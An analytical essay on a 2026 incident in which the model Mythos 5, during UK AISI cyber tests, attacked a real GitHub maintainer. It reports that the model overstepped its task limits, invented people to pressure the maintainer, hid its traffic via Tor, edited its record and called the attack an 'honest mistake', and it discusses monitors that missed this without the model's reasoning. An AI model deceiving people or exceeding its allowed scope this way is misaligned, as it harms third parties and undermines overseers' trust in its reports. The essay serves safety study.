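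Monitors should still take reasoning into account. The same monitor would have caught the unreleased research model, but probably only because the model's reasoning described the harm. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. A sensible compromise might be to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

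Controls on conduct did better. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block hacking whatever the motive, flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three transcripts Anthropic studied in depth, and would have ended every session almost immediately. Because the classifiers would also end a legitimate hacking exercise, testers switch them off.

### Invented people on GitHub

Before the incident, AISI's researchers had deliberately allowed internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, so that they could measure what models could do under realistic conditions. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, they ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks. On the morning of 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

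A review found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 came from a single sustained effort by one agent. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. The model invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under another name. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that it called the problem an "honest mistake"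 and appeared to correct it while trying to put the malicious code back. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

By inventing people, the agent falsified the provenance of its requests. To the maintainer, the requests looked like support from several independent people, and Tor hid where they came from. AISI could link the accounts because it had the agent's transcript, which nobody on GitHub could see. Even correctly tracing a request to an account might have led to the wrong agent, because later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind.

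Part of the model's intent is easy to establish. It edited the record after a challenge and disguised a second attempt as a correction, which makes little sense unless it meant to deceive whoever was reviewing the code. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". It is uncertain whether the model thought it was deceiving a person. UK AISI said in August that its evidence on this was mixed.

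The exercise was partly to blame. In some runs, faulty instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI hadn't explicitly told it to leave real people alone because AISI assumed that models with alignment training didn't need that instruction.

### Correcting the model's notes

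In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the GitHub incident. For AISI's investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the compaction summary that Mythos 5 was working from. The original summary called the people Mythos 5 was targeting "personas", presenting a guess as fact without saying how weak the evidence was.

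The researchers replaced such misleading words with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, including that the task never mentioned the maintainer's account and that the attack would affect real people. For each version, they either asked the model about the maintainer or let it continue in a simulated copy of the incident, where none of its actions reached the real internet.

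With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. (They counted preparing for a further attack as continuing.)

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, like Mythos 5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight at most in the other three.

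Questioning an agent may not establish its intent. Mythos 5 could judge the attack correctly, but that judgement didn't control what it did during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult jobs. Its answers may show only what it would have concluded if somebody had made it stop and think, so they may not prove, as a prosecutor might claim, that it knowingly attacked a real person.

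The researchers also examined the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Sometimes it argued in a circle, reasoning that a proper exercise wouldn't involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger.

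Every invalid reason favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as a sign of "motivated reasoning". That asymmetry alone isn't very strong evidence, because the maintainer was real and arguments that the maintainer was simulated would therefore tend to be worse. Two other findings are more persuasive. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 of these runs, and judged that the new evidence suggested a real maintainer in 18 and a simulated one in only one.

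The researchers think the motive was probably to complete the task, but say this is difficult to analyse. They had no access to the details of how Anthropic trained the model.

### Why did newer models attack less?

To see how common the behaviour was, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. It measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

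| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both score zero when judged only on conduct, but their reasoning for holding back differed. Opus 5.5's was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles disappeared.

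Anthropic and AISI agree that Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they don't agree on why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

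Anthropic's best evidence for its view comes from the September assessment. The company's researchers gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 more alignment training, including tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't finish. That model's reasoning averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same starting point, scored 4.1. The difference suggests that training can reduce biased reasoning, but the scores come from simulated tests, and the extra training might also have taught the model to recognise such tests.

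A rough calculation suggests how much of the improvement awareness could explain. Suppose a newer model writes that it suspects an alignment test in 80% of its runs and never attacks in those. If it attacks in 1% of all runs, it must attack in 5% of the rest, because 0.2 × 5% = 1%. That would still be far below Mythos 5's 60%, so suspicion would explain only a small part of the improvement. But the calculation misses suspicions the model doesn't write down. AISI found that models identify the purpose of the test more often when asked afterwards, and even Mythos 5 did so 45% of the time. AISI's caution therefore seems right, although Anthropic's explanation may also be right.

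### Does "it's only a simulation" count as an excuse?

A model tends to behave better when it suspects an alignment test, but it can behave worse when it thinks its targets are fake. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every such run, the model said that its surroundings, or the people in them, were fake. They were, so the tests arguably show little about how these models would treat real people.

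Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation. They point out that Mythos 5 said the same thing when it was attacking real targets. OpenAI has also reported reasoning of this kind in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. If a model attacks whenever it decides that a target is fake, the safety of real people depends on how rarely it makes that mistake:

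P(attack | real target) ≥ P(calls it fake | real target) × P(attack | calls it fake)

Suppose a model wrongly calls a target fake in 1% of real security jobs and attacks in 30% of the cases where it believes the target is fake. It would then attack real targets in at least 0.3% of real jobs, or 30 in every 10,000. This assumes that the model is as willing to attack when it mistakes a real system for a fake one as when the target really is fake. Evaluators most need to know whether that is true, but they can't safely test it.

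The advice is most convincing when a model breaks its instructions, because its actions are then out of bounds even if the target is fake. In 89% of AISI's simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra said that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved differently on the real internet, but its attacks still went beyond its assigned task. The advice doesn't mean that a simulated attack is as bad as a real one, or that a model must treat every exercise as real.

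AISI can give this advice without settling what a model believes because *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Christiano's definition depends on what the AI is trying to do, so a sincere belief that nobody was real would matter much more under that definition.

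### Detection, explanation and repair

Records and evidence about the model's aims helped with different parts of the response:

| | Records of what happened | Evidence of beliefs and aims |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tor traffic and signs of internet access led investigators to the runs | Written reasoning misled a monitor about Mythos 5 but exposed another model |
| Explanation | Transcripts showed the configuration errors, the sequence of actions and who controlled the fake accounts | Reruns and questions showed that the model's account of itself was unreliable |
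| Repair | Evaluators could restrict networks, add live monitoring and notify victims | Anthropic could train and test for biased reasoning |

Detection relied almost entirely on records, and succeeded only once somebody looked in the right place. General network monitoring alerted AISI after the event, since it had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. Anthropic found its incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts, but missed one because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It later searched 481 million, had a model review the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned around 40,000 of its own past transcripts.

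Investigators needed both the transcripts and the reruns to explain what Mythos 5 did. The transcripts showed that it had ignored signs that the situation was real, and the reruns showed that pointing out those signs often didn't change its actions. Investigators still couldn't say what it had believed when it published the package. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's account of its reasoning.

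Both organisations were also explaining failures they were partly responsible for, since Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had designed the test that let it reach GitHub. That makes outside review valuable. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to independently investigate the PyPI incident and the three other incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts and can talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. AISI is also sharing the GitHub transcripts with METR.

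The most urgent fixes didn't depend on knowing what the model believed, because they would help whether it was mistaken, indifferent or lying. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and it now plans to check that each task has a permitted solution.

Changing the model was harder. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for its biased reasoning, but found some clues in its training records. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was fake. The websites and applications in those episodes were in fact fake, and Anthropic suspects that so much training in simulations biases its models towards assuming they are in one.

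Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without early forms of the tasks that teach a model to accept failure. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it after alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two. Anthropic now considers removing those tasks a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned. It could reach this conclusion only because it had kept a record of the model's provenance.
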